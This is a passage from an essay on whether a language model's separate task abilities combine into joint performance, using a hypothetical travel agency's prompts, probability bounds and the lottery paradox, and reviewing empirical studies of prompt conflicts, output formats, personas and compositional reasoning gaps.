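These limits are implicit in the work of George Boole, and Maurice Fréchet later derived them explicitly. They hold however the two kinds of failure are related. If the failures are independent, the rate of success at both tasks is $0.75 \times 0.70 = 0.525$. But they may not be independent. A muddled booking may spoil both halves of the reply, which would bring the rate closer to 0.70. Or the model may be more thorough in some replies than in others, so that the replies with the most careful arithmetic also tend to have the longest summaries, which would bring the rate closer to 0.45.

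Suppose the agency's manager sees only a test report, which lists the model's best scores as 0.95 on totals and 0.90 on summaries. He multiplies them, gets 0.855, and concludes that the model will handle bookings at a threshold of 0.8. His mistake is to take one score from p and the other from q. Multiplying would have been harmless if one prompt had both scores and kept them when the model did both tasks in a run, because the joint rate would then be at least 0.85 however the failures overlapped.

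| Source of the two rates | Lowest joint rate | If independent | Highest joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.25 | 0.285 | 0.30 |
| q | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| r | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.70 |
| Totals from p, summaries from q | 0.85 | 0.855 | 0.90 |

No prompt corresponds to the last row. Even the worst case in that row is better than the best case for any prompt the agency has. The two best scores set an upper limit, because no prompt can beat 0.90 on summaries and so none can beat 0.90 on both tasks together (still assuming that each task keeps its rate). But they set no lower limit above zero, because as far as the manager can tell from the report, p might never produce a short summary, q might never produce a correct total, and r might not exist.

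### Three causes

The agency has difficulty mainly because its prompts conflict. In the purest case, the only prompts would be p, which gets every total right but makes every summary too long, and q, which does the reverse. Every success rate would then be 0 or 1, so lowering the threshold would not help. The woman with two pairs of glasses faces the same kind of conflict. Agglomeration also fails this way on Brown's analysis, which holds that an agent can do something only if some action open to them guarantees it.

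A model may also fall short when nothing conflicts, because it can succeed often at each task but less often at both. Suppose that under a single prompt, a model gets totals and summaries each right 85% of the time, and it keeps both rates on whole bookings. If the failures are independent, it gets both right about 72% of the time. At a threshold of 80%, it has separate abilities and shared-prompt ability, but not joint performance.

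The same problem arises in the theory of rational belief. In *The Logic of Risky Knowledge*, Kyburg considers what happens if we accept any statement whose probability on the evidence is high enough. His example is two draws, with replacement, from an urn of 100 balls, one of them black. The probability that any one draw is not black is 0.99, but the probability that neither is black is 0.9801. If the threshold is 0.99, we may accept the statement that the first ball is not black and the statement that the second is not black, but not their conjunction.

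Arló Costa's *Non-Adjunctive Inference and Classical Modalities* (2005) discusses the same failure by treating "it is highly probable that" as an operator, like "necessarily". This operator obeys M, the rule that takes us from "A and B" to each part, because neither part can be less probable than the whole, but it does not obey C, the rule of agglomeration.

With enough statements, the problem becomes a paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 chance of losing. If we believe whatever is more than 99% probable, we will believe of each ticket that it will lose. Putting these beliefs together, we will believe that no ticket will win, though we know that one will. Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, traces the paradox to three principles that conflict:

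- It is rational to believe a proposition if and only if it is rational to have a degree of belief in it above some high threshold.
- If it is rational to believe each of two propositions, it is rational to believe both together.
- It is never rational to believe an explicit contradiction.

Very few philosophers would give up the ban on contradictions. The earliest response was to drop the principle about believing both together, but most later came to think this gave up too much and looked for a replacement for the threshold. Douven says philosophers are nowhere near a consensus.

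Giving up agglomeration seems much easier for success rates than for beliefs. We rely on combining our beliefs when we reason, but nobody has any reason to insist that a model which gets 85% of totals right and 85% of summaries right must also get 85% of bookings right. Once we define "can" by a threshold success rate, agglomeration fails as a matter of arithmetic, so there is no paradox.

We could instead try to save agglomeration by dropping the threshold. In *Probability and Danger*, Williamson argues that knowledge depends on safety, which he explains by what happens in close possible worlds rather than by probability. If something is safe when it holds in every close world, then two safe things are safe together, for the same reason that two necessary truths are necessary together. We could likewise say that a model can do a task under a prompt if it succeeds in every run sufficiently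 like the actual one. A model that can do each of two tasks under the same prompt could then do both under that prompt.

But language models usually pick their words partly at random. If 1 total in 20 is wrong under p, a run in which the next total is wrong doesn't seem remote, so on this definition the model can't add up a price list. If we count such runs as remote, we may have to say that the model can get a long series of totals right, even though it nearly always makes a mistake somewhere in the series. Williamson similarly holds that, in extreme cases, people know truths that are objectively improbable. A travel agency that wants to know how many of its replies will be right is better off with success rates.

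One could also set a lower threshold for doing both tasks, such as $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. This accounts for the success rates multiplying, at least if the failures are independent, but it doesn't make p and q any more compatible. The agency's best joint rate in that case is still 0.525, which is below 0.64.

These two causes correspond to two parts of the definition of ability. Mandelkern writes Brown's "can" as $\Diamond\Box$, where the possibility operator picks an action and the necessity operator requires the result in all its outcomes. The orthodox analysis has a similar structure, with "there are some conditions" followed by "reliably". Prompts can conflict because two results can each be possible without being possible together. On Brown's analysis, nothing further goes wrong once we have fixed the action, because an action that guarantees each of two results guarantees both. But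 "reliably" means only a high success rate, and a model can have a high success rate on each of two tasks without having one on both together. So on the orthodox analysis, abilities can fail to combine at both stages.

The remaining cause is that doing one task may interfere with the other in the same run. So far we have assumed that the model succeeds at each half of a booking as often as it does at that task alone. But suppose that under r, it gets only 60% of totals right on whole bookings, instead of 75%, and keeps only 65% of summaries short enough, instead of 70%. The joint rate then lies between 0.25 and 0.60, and is 0.39 if the failures are independent. One task can also improve the other. If working through the prices helps the model identify which parts of the itinerary matter, the joint rate may be higher than the separate scores suggest, and may even exceed 0.70. The limits from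 Boole and Fréchet are guaranteed only when they are calculated from the rates in the joint run, not from separate tests.

The agency can tell which cause is at work by scoring the two halves of each reply as well as the whole:

| Comparison | What a drop indicates |
|---|---|
| The best score on each task, against r's score on the same task alone | The prompts conflict |
| r's score on a task alone, against its score on that half of a booking | The tasks disturb each other |
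| r's score on each half of a booking, against its score on whole bookings | The two rates combine to a lower one |

Several of these drops may occur together, but distinguishing them is useful because their remedies differ. A better shared prompt would help with the first, and doing the tasks in separate runs would help with the second. If the customer needs both halves to be right, the third would remain even with separate runs, and would shrink only if the model became more reliable at the tasks or its failures on the two tasks coincided more often.

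### When abilities do combine

Whether agglomeration is valid depends on which prompts are available. The condition they must meet is easiest to find for prompts that guarantee their results, so this section starts with those and returns to success rates afterwards.

In the usual possible-worlds semantics, necessity always agglomerates, so logicians need a more general semantics to study operators that don't. Arló Costa uses neighbourhood models, in which each world has a list of propositions, and the operator applies to a proposition at a world if the proposition is on that world's list. A proposition is a set of worlds, so "A and B" is the overlap of the sets for A and B. *Pointwise intersection in neighbourhood modal logic* (2018) states the standard result that agglomeration holds if the overlap of any two sets on a world's list is also on that list.

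We can apply this to prompts by listing every result that some prompt guarantees. Let $O(x)$ be the set of outcomes that might come about if we run the model under prompt $x$. Then prompt $x$ guarantees A if A is true in every outcome in $O(x)$. The condition on the list becomes a condition on prompts:

$$\text{for any } p \text{ and } q \text{ there is an } r \text{ such that } O(r) \subseteq O(p) \cap O(q)$$

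In other words, for any two prompts there must be a third that guarantees everything that each of them guarantees.

If the condition holds, agglomeration follows. Suppose p guarantees A and q guarantees B. Every outcome of r is an outcome of both p and q, so A and B are both true in it. Therefore r guarantees both.

The reverse is also true. The most specific thing p guarantees is that the outcome will be in $O(p)$, and the most specific thing q guarantees is that it will be in $O(q)$. If agglomeration is always valid, some prompt must guarantee that the outcome will be in both sets, and that prompt is the r we need.

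Requiring that abilities always combine is very demanding, because it implies that there is a universal prompt, one that guarantees everything that any prompt guarantees. A model accepts texts only up to some maximum length, made up from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of prompts is huge but finite. If abilities always combined, we could start with two prompts, find a third that guarantees everything either of them does, pair that one with a fourth, and so on through the whole collection. The last prompt we found would be universal. Arló Costa notes the formal version of this result for finite models.

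We can be quite sure that a model that obeys simple instructions has no universal prompt, meaning one that guarantees everything its other prompts guarantee. If "Reply only in French" guarantees a reply entirely in French, and "Reply only in English" guarantees one entirely in English, a universal prompt would have to guarantee a reply that is both, which is impossible. So agglomeration, the inference from being able to do each task to being able to do both together, is not valid as a general rule. Two particular abilities may still combine, but we need to know something about the tasks or the prompts to conclude that they do.

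The obvious way to look for one prompt that can do both tasks is to write one set of instructions after the other. This sometimes works, but it isn't logically guaranteed to. The agency's merged prompt combines instructions this way, and it does worse than p on totals and worse than q on summaries.

With success rates in place of guarantees, a prompt can do the work of two in a weaker or a stronger sense. If r reaches the threshold on every task on which p or q reaches it, the model has shared-prompt ability for those tasks. That isn't enough for joint performance, because of the multiplication. At a threshold of 0.8, a prompt that just reaches it on each task might get both right only 60% of the time. To be certain of joint performance however the failures overlap, it is enough that the prompt has this success rate on each task in the joint run:

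$$\frac{1+t}{2}$$

The chance of failing at each task is then at most half the chance of failure that the threshold allows for both tasks together. For a threshold of 0.8, this means a success rate of at least 0.9 on each task. That requirement is stricter than necessary, because the two rates only need to add up to at least 1.8, so 0.95 and 0.85 would also work.

Kyburg points out one safe way to combine results without any of this. We can't always join two accepted statements, but we can join any two that follow from a single accepted statement. Suppose the agency tests whole bookings and finds that 80% of replies get everything right. Then at least 80% of replies have a correct total, at least 80% have a short summary, and at least 80% have both. Testing the whole therefore supports conclusions about the parts in that run and any combination of them, but testing only the parts doesn't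 show how often the whole is right.

### One rule that contains both prompts

There is a serious objection to the distinction between separate abilities and shared-prompt ability. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from test items to inputs. Nothing prevents us from defining a strategy u by the rule "if the item is a price list, use p, and if it is an itinerary, use q". Then:

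$$s_A(u) = s_A(p) = 0.95 \qquad s_B(u) = s_B(q) = 0.90$$

The model can therefore reach 0.8 on both tasks with a single strategy, which uses one prompt if it gets the first task and the other if it gets the second. Any two prompts can be combined this way, so it seems that a model that can do each task under its own prompt can always do both under a shared one, and that the problem comes only from arbitrarily excluding conditional rules.

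Unlike the strategy that works out 23 + 34 itself and tells the model to repeat the answer, u only sorts the prices and itineraries, and leaves the model to add up or summarize them. The conditional analysis wouldn't exclude u either, because the totals the model gives under u should still pass the behavioural test for being directed at addition. So anyone who accepts Harding and Sharadin's definition of a strategy has to accept u.

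The objection succeeds for tasks like the agency's, where the two kinds of item are easy to tell apart. If "shared-prompt ability" required only a shared strategy, the model would have it at a threshold of 0.8. But saying that the model has this ability would then be much less informative than it sounds, because a strategy could assign each item its own prompt. "One strategy works for all the items" would mean only "for each item, some prompt works", which is what we wanted to distinguish from "one prompt works for all the items".

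Requiring a fixed prompt is also not arbitrary when the model's user has to use one. If the agency's website puts the same instructions in front of every message, u is not available there, however well it is defined. Harding and Sharadin's own notion of ability in a given deployment gives this result. But if the staff can write a new prompt for each message, u describes what they already do.

Even where u is available, it has to sort the items correctly. Customers write in their own words, and a simple rule that looks for "total" or "summary" will get some messages wrong. Suppose it sorts 80% of each kind correctly, and its errors have nothing to do with how hard the item is. Then the success rates are:

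$$s_A = 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.84$$

$$s_B = 0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.78$$

The model still reaches 0.8 on totals but no longer does on summaries. A rule that sorted by coin toss would get 0.675 and 0.60, which is worse on both tasks than using r for everything. For some tasks, sorting the inputs correctly requires doing most of the task itself. If one prompt suited genuine Ming vases and another suited forgeries, a rule that chose between them correctly would already have told the genuine vases from the forgeries, which is Kevin's job.

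The strategy u doesn't help with joint performance. It has one prompt for price lists and another for itineraries, but a booking contains both. Because u is a function, it gives each booking a single prompt, and the model has to do both tasks under that prompt. If the prompt is p, at most 30% of replies will be fully right, and if it is q, at most 40%. The prompt could include both p and q, with a note on which applies to which half of the booking, but that is a merged prompt like r, and the agency would have to test it like any other.

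A more elaborate strategy might do somewhat better by using different prompts for different bookings. Suppose r gets 70 bookings in 100 fully right, and p gets exactly the other 30 right. A rule that always picked the right prompt would get all 100. But this requires predicting which bookings the model will get wrong under r, which is much harder than telling a price list from an itinerary and may not be possible without checking the answers. If every booking is equally hard and failures are random, choosing between prompts this way gains nothing over always using r.

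The agency could instead have a program split each booking in two, run the model on the price list under p and on the itinerary under q, and combine the answers. If the failures are independent, the manager's figure of 0.855 would then be right, but it would be the success rate of the program and two runs together, not of the model in a single run.

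## Do different tasks need conflicting prompts in practice?

The travel agency's success rates are imaginary. To find out whether real models have the same problem, we need a table of real scores for every prompt on every task. Few researchers have set out to make such a table, but several have published scores that fill in part of one.

### Step-by-step reasoning

Chain-of-thought prompting means asking a model to reason step by step before it answers. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which covers more than 100 papers and adds tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, reports that this helps mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, direct answers were almost as accurate unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. If reasoning helps with one task and makes no difference to another, the same prompt can ask for it on both, so the tasks conflict only if reasoning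 makes the model worse at one of them.

In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such tasks in psychology, among those that people do worse when they think in words. In one, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow the rules of an artificial grammar and has to say whether a new string follows them too. On 4,400 of these questions, GPT-4o got 87.5% right when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Guessing would get 50%. Another task asks whether two statements contradict each other, such as "if A then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". Reasoning raised GPT-4o's score on this task from 53.2% to 93.9%.

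Liu and colleagues didn't ask whether one prompt could serve for both tasks. But five of their models did both tasks in both ways, so we can put the scores side by side (the logic scores are for statements from MNLI, a standard dataset):

| Model | Grammar, direct | Grammar, reasoning | Logic, direct | Logic, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% | 53.2% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% | 55.6% | 81.6% |
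| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% | 65.2% | 67.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% | 73.2% | 68.2% |

GPT-4o is in the same position as the agency. At any threshold above 64.4% and up to 87.5%, it can do one task only when it reasons and the other only when it doesn't. Llama 3.1 70B has the same problem between 57.1% and 65.9%. The other three models don't. Claude 3.5 Sonnet does slightly better on both tasks when it reasons, while Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro do better on both when they don't.

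Liu and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o's reasoning about the grammars by prompting it to use kinds of reasoning that suited the task, and by using "tree of thought", which has the model explore several lines of reasoning. Neither method scored close to direct answering. Wording did help on a different task, in which the model learned the labels of ten vehicles over repeated rounds. GPT-4o needed 2.9 rounds on average when it answered directly but 12.5 when it reasoned, apparently because it kept looking for a general rule when the rule had exceptions. When the prompt told it to match license plates, it did as well with reasoning as without. Liu and colleagues say that the variations they tried were not exhaustive.

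One obvious candidate is the prompt "If you are given strings of letters, answer at once. If you are given two statements, reason first." This is a single fixed text, whereas the agency's strategy u chose between two prompts from outside the model. GPT-4o could very probably tell strings from statements. If it also followed the instruction, it would score close to 87.5% and 93.9%, and the conflict would disappear. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues report no such test, but the same reasoning applies to any two tasks that are easy to tell apart.

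Tasks don't need conflicting prompts when the difference between them is reasoning that the prompt can't switch off. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before every answer, got 57.7% right on a sample of 440 grammar questions, while GPT-4o, answering directly, got 94.0%.

Many later models let the user choose how much they reason. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested nine models, each with the same range of reasoning settings on every task. Some questions were very easy, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but had irrelevant statements about probability in the middle. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but 85–90% with a lot. On "zebra puzzles", which involve working out from clues who has which position and properties, its accuracy rose overall as the reasoning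 setting increased, though it dipped in between.

So the best setting for counting fruit was not the best for the puzzles. But at a threshold of 80%, this would not matter, because Claude Opus 4 still counts well enough at the setting with the most reasoning. When Gema and colleagues let the model decide how long to reason, its longer attempts were less accurate on both tasks, so there was no trade-off between the tasks.

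More recent work suggests that the right amount of reasoning still depends on the task. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended reasoning helps with questions about what a speaker really means, but sometimes leads a model to abandon a correct first answer to a trick question about physics. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models do best with a moderate amount of reasoning on questions about what other people believe or intend. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) is perhaps the most worrying for the agency. It tested 15 models and found that explicit reasoning can make them worse at obeying constraints set by the user, such as a fifty-word limit on a summary.

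### Output formats

The billing program in the opening example needs the total to be correct and the reply to contain nothing else. A conditional instruction won't help because both requirements apply to the same reply.

Software often requires a model to reply in JSON, a format with labelled fields that other programs can read. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tam and colleagues that strict formats reduce performance on reasoning tasks by 10–30%. One explanation is that a model may have to fill in the answer field before it has finished reasoning.

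The size of the loss depends very much on how one asks for the format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compares four ways of getting answers to hard mathematics problems from GPT-4o-mini:

| Setting | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning in ordinary text | 60% |
| JSON mode, which requires valid JSON but no particular fields | 51% |
| Detailed instructions in the prompt to use JSON | 34% |
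| Forced function calling | 10% |

With forced function calling, the model must reply with the inputs for a function in another program. In practice it writes nothing before them, so it has very little room to write out its reasoning.

GPT-4o-mini can solve many of these problems while producing output for a program. In JSON mode, it produced valid JSON and solved 51% of the problems, nine points below its score with ordinary text, a difference that was not statistically significant. Someone who saw only the top and bottom rows might wrongly conclude that it can't do both. There may be a small conflict for someone whose threshold is 55%, but the drop to 10% reflects forced function calling, not what the model can do in general.

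*The Format Tax* (2026) is a broader study, covering ten models, four tasks and four formats. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, mostly lost accuracy when they had to answer in a set format, whether or not software enforced it. Recent closed-weight models, which are available only through the companies that own them, lost almost none. The open-weight models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they could reason freely first and then produce the formatted answer, either in a second pass or after extended reasoning.

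This weakens the billing example as a description of current models, because the example assumed no hidden reasoning before the answer. A model that can reason in hidden text first can then reply with only a number, so the two prompts no longer conflict.

### Personas and worked examples

A persona prompt tells the model to answer as some kind of person, usually an expert. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tried 12 of these on six models. They found that personas tend to help with matters of style and with refusing harmful requests, but make models worse at recalling facts. The effect was largest in Llama-3.1-8B:

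| Prompt for Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU accuracy | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 68.4% | 52.9% |
| Matching expert persona | 46.3% | 62.0% |

The apparent conflict at a threshold of 60% is doubtful for two reasons. First, the second row combines results from several prompts, because "matching" means that Hu and colleagues chose the persona to suit each category of question. Second, the drop on MMLU is suspiciously large. On social science, the score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A persona that only impaired the model's recall shouldn't push the score below that level. It seems more likely that the persona changed how the model gave its answers, and that the scoring software parsed many of them incorrectly.

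Hu and colleagues come closest to a full table. They report how every persona affected Qwen2.5-7B's score in each of the eight categories of MT-Bench, a test in which another model grades open-ended replies out of ten. Most of the expert personas lowered Qwen's overall score, so the best single prompt for general use may be one with no persona. A persona doesn't always help even in its own field. The coding expert persona lowered Qwen's coding score from 7.40 to 6.75. Mistral-7B, when asked for the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, correctly answered 35/36 without a persona but answered incorrectly with a mathematics expert persona.

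A prompt that helps one model can also hurt another. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares children with models that take both images and text on cognitive tests. On pattern-completion puzzles, the same expert prompt raised the accuracy of one version of InternVL by 12.7 points and lowered that of a smaller version by 20.3.

Worked examples can create a different kind of conflict. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to pick the even number from a pair. When the examples included [3, 4] → 4, it was right 94% of the time. When the even number came first in every example, as in [2, 5] → 2 and [4, 3] → 4, it was right 0% of the time. The model could still recognize even numbers, but these examples fitted "pick the first number" equally well, and activity inside the model indicated that they had triggered that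 task instead.

If the examples are the only sign of which task we want, no single set of them can work for both tasks. Given [5, 8], the right answer is 5 if the task is to pick the first number and 8 if it is to pick the even one. This conflict is real but not very interesting, since it is like asking for a reply entirely in French and entirely in English. We can resolve it by writing "first" or "even" next to each pair.

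### Effects of scoring

Models may depend on their prompts less than researchers have thought. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, which differed in wording and in details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers.

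Multiple-choice benchmarks are often marked by taking the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without reading a reply. Marked this way, Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, depending on the template. When Hua and colleagues had another language model compare the replies with the correct answers instead, Gemma-2's average rose to 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across templates. (They also say that these scores span 17 points, but twelve scores with that range would have a standard deviation of more than 3 points, so they probably meant 1.7.) The spread was low for every model and benchmark they marked with a language model, and human markers largely agreed with its verdicts.

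Hua and colleagues used the same 12 templates for all three multiple-choice benchmarks, so their results are direct evidence on whether tasks can share a prompt. If the choice of template hardly changes any of the three scores, one template works for all three benchmarks.

This is good evidence that rewording a question doesn't matter much. It is weaker evidence about instructions that change how a model goes about a task, such as telling it to reason first. Strict marking is also sometimes correct, because a person would accept "The total is 412" as the answer to a sum, but a billing program that expects only a number would crash.

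Stable averages can also hide a lot of variation between questions. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions from each benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% of those checked had the same verdict under all 12 templates. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put each question from the same benchmark to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times per prompt, sometimes beginning with "Please" and sometimes with "I order you". For GPT-4o, the choice of opening changed the success rate on some questions by up to 60 points, but in both directions, and the differences balanced out over the whole set.

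Whether there is a conflict here depends on what we count as a task. Politeness makes no difference on GPQA Diamond as a whole, but if each question is a separate task, "please" works better for some and "I order you" works better for others. Someone who wants a generally capable assistant can ignore this, but it matters to someone who needs reliable answers to two particular questions.

### What a search for prompts can establish

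One prompt that works for both tasks is enough to prove that a model can do both under the same prompt, but nobody could test enough prompts to rule this out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible 100-token prompts.

We might hope to learn something by sampling. Suppose we draw $n$ prompts at random from some large collection, and a fraction $f$ of that collection would work for both tasks. The chance that we miss all of the working prompts is:

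$$(1-f)^n$$

Hua and colleagues used 12 templates. If one in five prompts in a large collection worked, 12 random draws would miss them all about 7% of the time. After 300 random draws that all failed, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the prompts in the collection work. But 1% of a huge collection is still many prompts, and we need only one. There may also be better prompts outside the collection.

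A smarter search would improve prompts as it went. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) tests automatic tuning of the standing instructions in systems, most of which combine several language-model agents. Tuning raised average performance on seven of nine tasks, by up to 10 points on a set of programming problems. It might improve a shared prompt just as much, but these prompts were tuned separately for each task, so the study did not search for a single prompt that could do two tasks.

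*Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models can write variations of a prompt but can't predict which will be most effective, so each candidate has to be tested rather than chosen by asking a model.

Merging two prompts that work, the agency's first idea, often produces a poor prompt. In *LEVANTE-bench*, combining every addition to the prompt often did worse than the best single addition, although on a vocabulary test the full combination did better than any of its parts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* describes a reasoning template that worked well alone, but less well inside a longer prompt that also included an instruction to begin with the conclusion. In cases like these, the merged prompt's failure mostly shows that its instructions interfered with each other, and a different prompt might still work.

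Searches can also find prompts that only appear to work. Suppose the agency tests forty versions of a prompt on 50 price lists each, and every version has a true success rate of 75% on totals. Each version has about a one-in-four chance of scoring 80% or more by luck, so about ten probably will. In a real example from *LEVANTE-bench*, one model's apparent best result, 62.7%, was not significant after allowing for the model's bias towards particular answers. The remedy is to test the winning prompt again on new items.

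### How common is true conflict?

No study described here proves that two tasks of practical interest can't share a prompt. Even the GPT-4o results on grammars and logic show only that a few ways of prompting fail.

Conflicts as large as that one are probably unusual. Liu and colleagues looked for tasks on which reasoning would do harm. They took 100,000 random samples from 378 score changes in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, and no sample had a greater average drop than their own 50 scores. Gema and colleagues also had to construct new tasks, because on standard arithmetic tests the models stayed accurate however long they reasoned.

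The conflict over output formats seems to have nearly vanished in the best commercial models, and changes in wording affect modern models fairly little. But the improvement isn't uniform. Extended reasoning is one way to resolve the conflict over formats, but it also made Claude Opus 4 worse at counting fruit. Among the models that Hu and colleagues tested, those with more training in following instructions gained more from personas on safety and lost more on MMLU. These models were small, so the result may not hold for large ones, but a model that follows instructions better is not always less affected by conflicting ones.

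I expect that, for two tasks that are easy to tell apart, a current commercial model will usually have some prompt that works for both at any reasonable threshold. I am less confident about small open-weight models and about thresholds so close to the model's best scores that losing a few points means failing. Conflict also seems more likely when users can't change the setting that causes it, for example when a product always forces function calling or uses a fixed amount of reasoning.

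In the billing example, a model with no hidden reasoning has nowhere to write out its intermediate steps. This is a better reason to expect every prompt to fail than a long list of prompts that have already failed.

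## How well do scores on separate subtasks predict performance on a combined task?

Even when two tasks can share a prompt, a model may do badly when it has to do both in one run. Researchers usually test for this by comparing its score on the combined task with the product of its scores on the parts. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, call the difference the reasoning gap:

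$$\Delta = S_{\text{comp}} - S_1 \times S_2$$

If a model gets 90% of one kind of question right and 80% of another, we would expect it to get both questions right in 72% of pairs. If it does so in only 60% of pairs, the gap is −12 points.

The product of the two separate scores is the right prediction only if the model does each part as well in the combined task as it does alone, and if its successes are independent, meaning that getting one part right doesn't change the chance of getting the other right. The second assumption often fails. Suppose that one pair in five is so badly worded that the model gets both parts wrong, and that it gets everything else right. It then scores 80% on each part and 80% on pairs, which is 16 points above the product of 64%, even though combining the parts didn't improve its performance on either. If doing both at once also lowered its score on pairs by 16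 points, that score would equal the product, and comparing the two wouldn't reveal the drop.

The Boole–Fréchet bounds give the range of possible combined scores without assuming that success on one part is independent of success on the other. If a model scores 90% on one part and 80% on the other, and keeps both rates in the combined test, it will get between 70% and 80% of pairs right. Sampling error aside, a score below 70% means the model did worse on at least one part in the combined test, and a score above 80% means it did better on at least one. A score in between could result from how the failures overlap, without any change in either rate.

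The product of the subtask scores already accounts for errors on each subtask, so a model with a gap of zero may still fall short of the reliability threshold on the combined task.

### Two simple rules

Xu, Shi and Liang (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, taught models two simple rules through ten worked examples in the prompt. An asterisk before a word meant to write it in capitals, and brackets around two words meant to swap them. In a first test, Llama models scored about 90% on each rule alone, but 20% or less when the examples showed the rules separately and the question required both. In a fuller set of results, Llama 2 70B scored 100% on each rule and 37% on the combination.

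These scores are far too low for overlapping failures to explain. But when the examples combined the two rules, Llama 2 70B got 100% of the combined questions right. The model could therefore do both tasks in one run, although the first prompt had not brought this out. Xu and colleagues treat the second test as different because the model can learn the combination directly from the examples. That is a fair point about learning, but for the orthodox analysis it matters only that the model reliably capitalizes and swaps the words itself under some prompt.

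Xu and colleagues argue that models do well when the two rules apply to different parts of the input, but this doesn't always hold. Llama 2 70B scored 100% and 99% on the separate tasks of adding one to a number and capitalizing a word, and 97% when it had to add one to a number and capitalize the word next to it. The original Llama 30B scored 100% on adding one to a number and 100% on putting a verb in the past tense, but only 14% on both together.

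We can't tell from these scores which half went wrong, because only completely correct answers counted. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) used the same set of tasks to examine the errors more closely. They gave 12 models examples of each rule alone and of the combination, and varied the number of each kind. More examples of each rule alone generally lowered the score on combined questions, although one would expect them to help. Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% when the number of examples of each rule went from 2 to 30.

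On questions that needed both rules, the models often applied just one. The more examples of the first rule there were, the more often a model applied only that rule. Adding single-rule examples made little difference when Liu, Xu and colleagues changed the symbols in the combined examples and questions so that they no longer matched those in the single-rule examples. The models seemed to be matching symbols to decide which examples were relevant.

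More examples of the combined task raised scores on combined questions but lowered them on questions that needed only one rule. The prompts therefore conflict, but the conflict is between the combined task and its parts, not between the two parts. It seems possible to reduce this conflict. Liu, Xu and colleagues rewrote each single-rule example as a combined example with a special symbol in place of the missing step. This made it clear which step each example illustrated, and performance on the combined questions improved.

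### Chained mathematics problems

Hosseini and colleagues paired problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many female unicorns live in the Scottish Highlands, given that a third of the world's 27 unicorns live there and two thirds of those are female. The answer, 6, becomes the size of Peter's locker in cubic inches in the second problem. Peter's locker is a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's. A model has to find the 6 and then use it to work out that Timothy's locker is 48 cubic inches.

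Each model answered 1,200 of these pairs. It also answered the original problems, and the second questions with the right number already filled in. Most models did worse on the pairs than the product of their separate scores. The cheaper models had gaps 2 to 12 times as large as the more expensive ones in the same families, even though their separate scores were similar or only slightly lower. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves more than 80% of the problems in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, but it solved fewer than 60% of these pairs. (Press and colleagues, who had earlier named the "compositionality gap" in questions that require combining facts, found that it didn't shrink as GPT-3 models got bigger.)

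Hosseini and colleagues also scored the first answer in each pair, which shows where the models went wrong. Several models got the first question right less often when the second one followed it, though they didn't need the second to answer the first. They overlooked details such as "per month". They also did worse on the second question than when they had it alone, even in pairs where they got the first one right. But having both questions in the prompt did little harm when the second didn't depend on the first, so the difficulty was mostly in using one result to get the next.

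This is good evidence that the tasks interfere with each other. If some pairs were just harder than others on both questions, the pairs in which a model got the first question right would tend to be the easy ones, and we would expect its score on the second question to be higher on those pairs.

The experiment provides less evidence about whether the prompts caused the gap. Hosseini and colleagues used eight worked examples for the separate problems and a different eight for the pairs, and they took each model's better result from prompts with and without a preamble about the format. But small models improved considerably on the pairs when asked for Python code instead of prose, so some of the original gap was due to how the prompts asked for answers.

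### Failure with the intermediate answers supplied

Wang, Ma and colleagues have since tried to find out how much help a model needs before it can solve the whole problem. In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), they had GPT-5.4 divide 354 mathematics problems into intermediate steps. They gave six models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.1, each step alone and then the whole problem with three levels of help:

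- no help,
- a list of the steps,
- a list of the steps with the correct answer to each.

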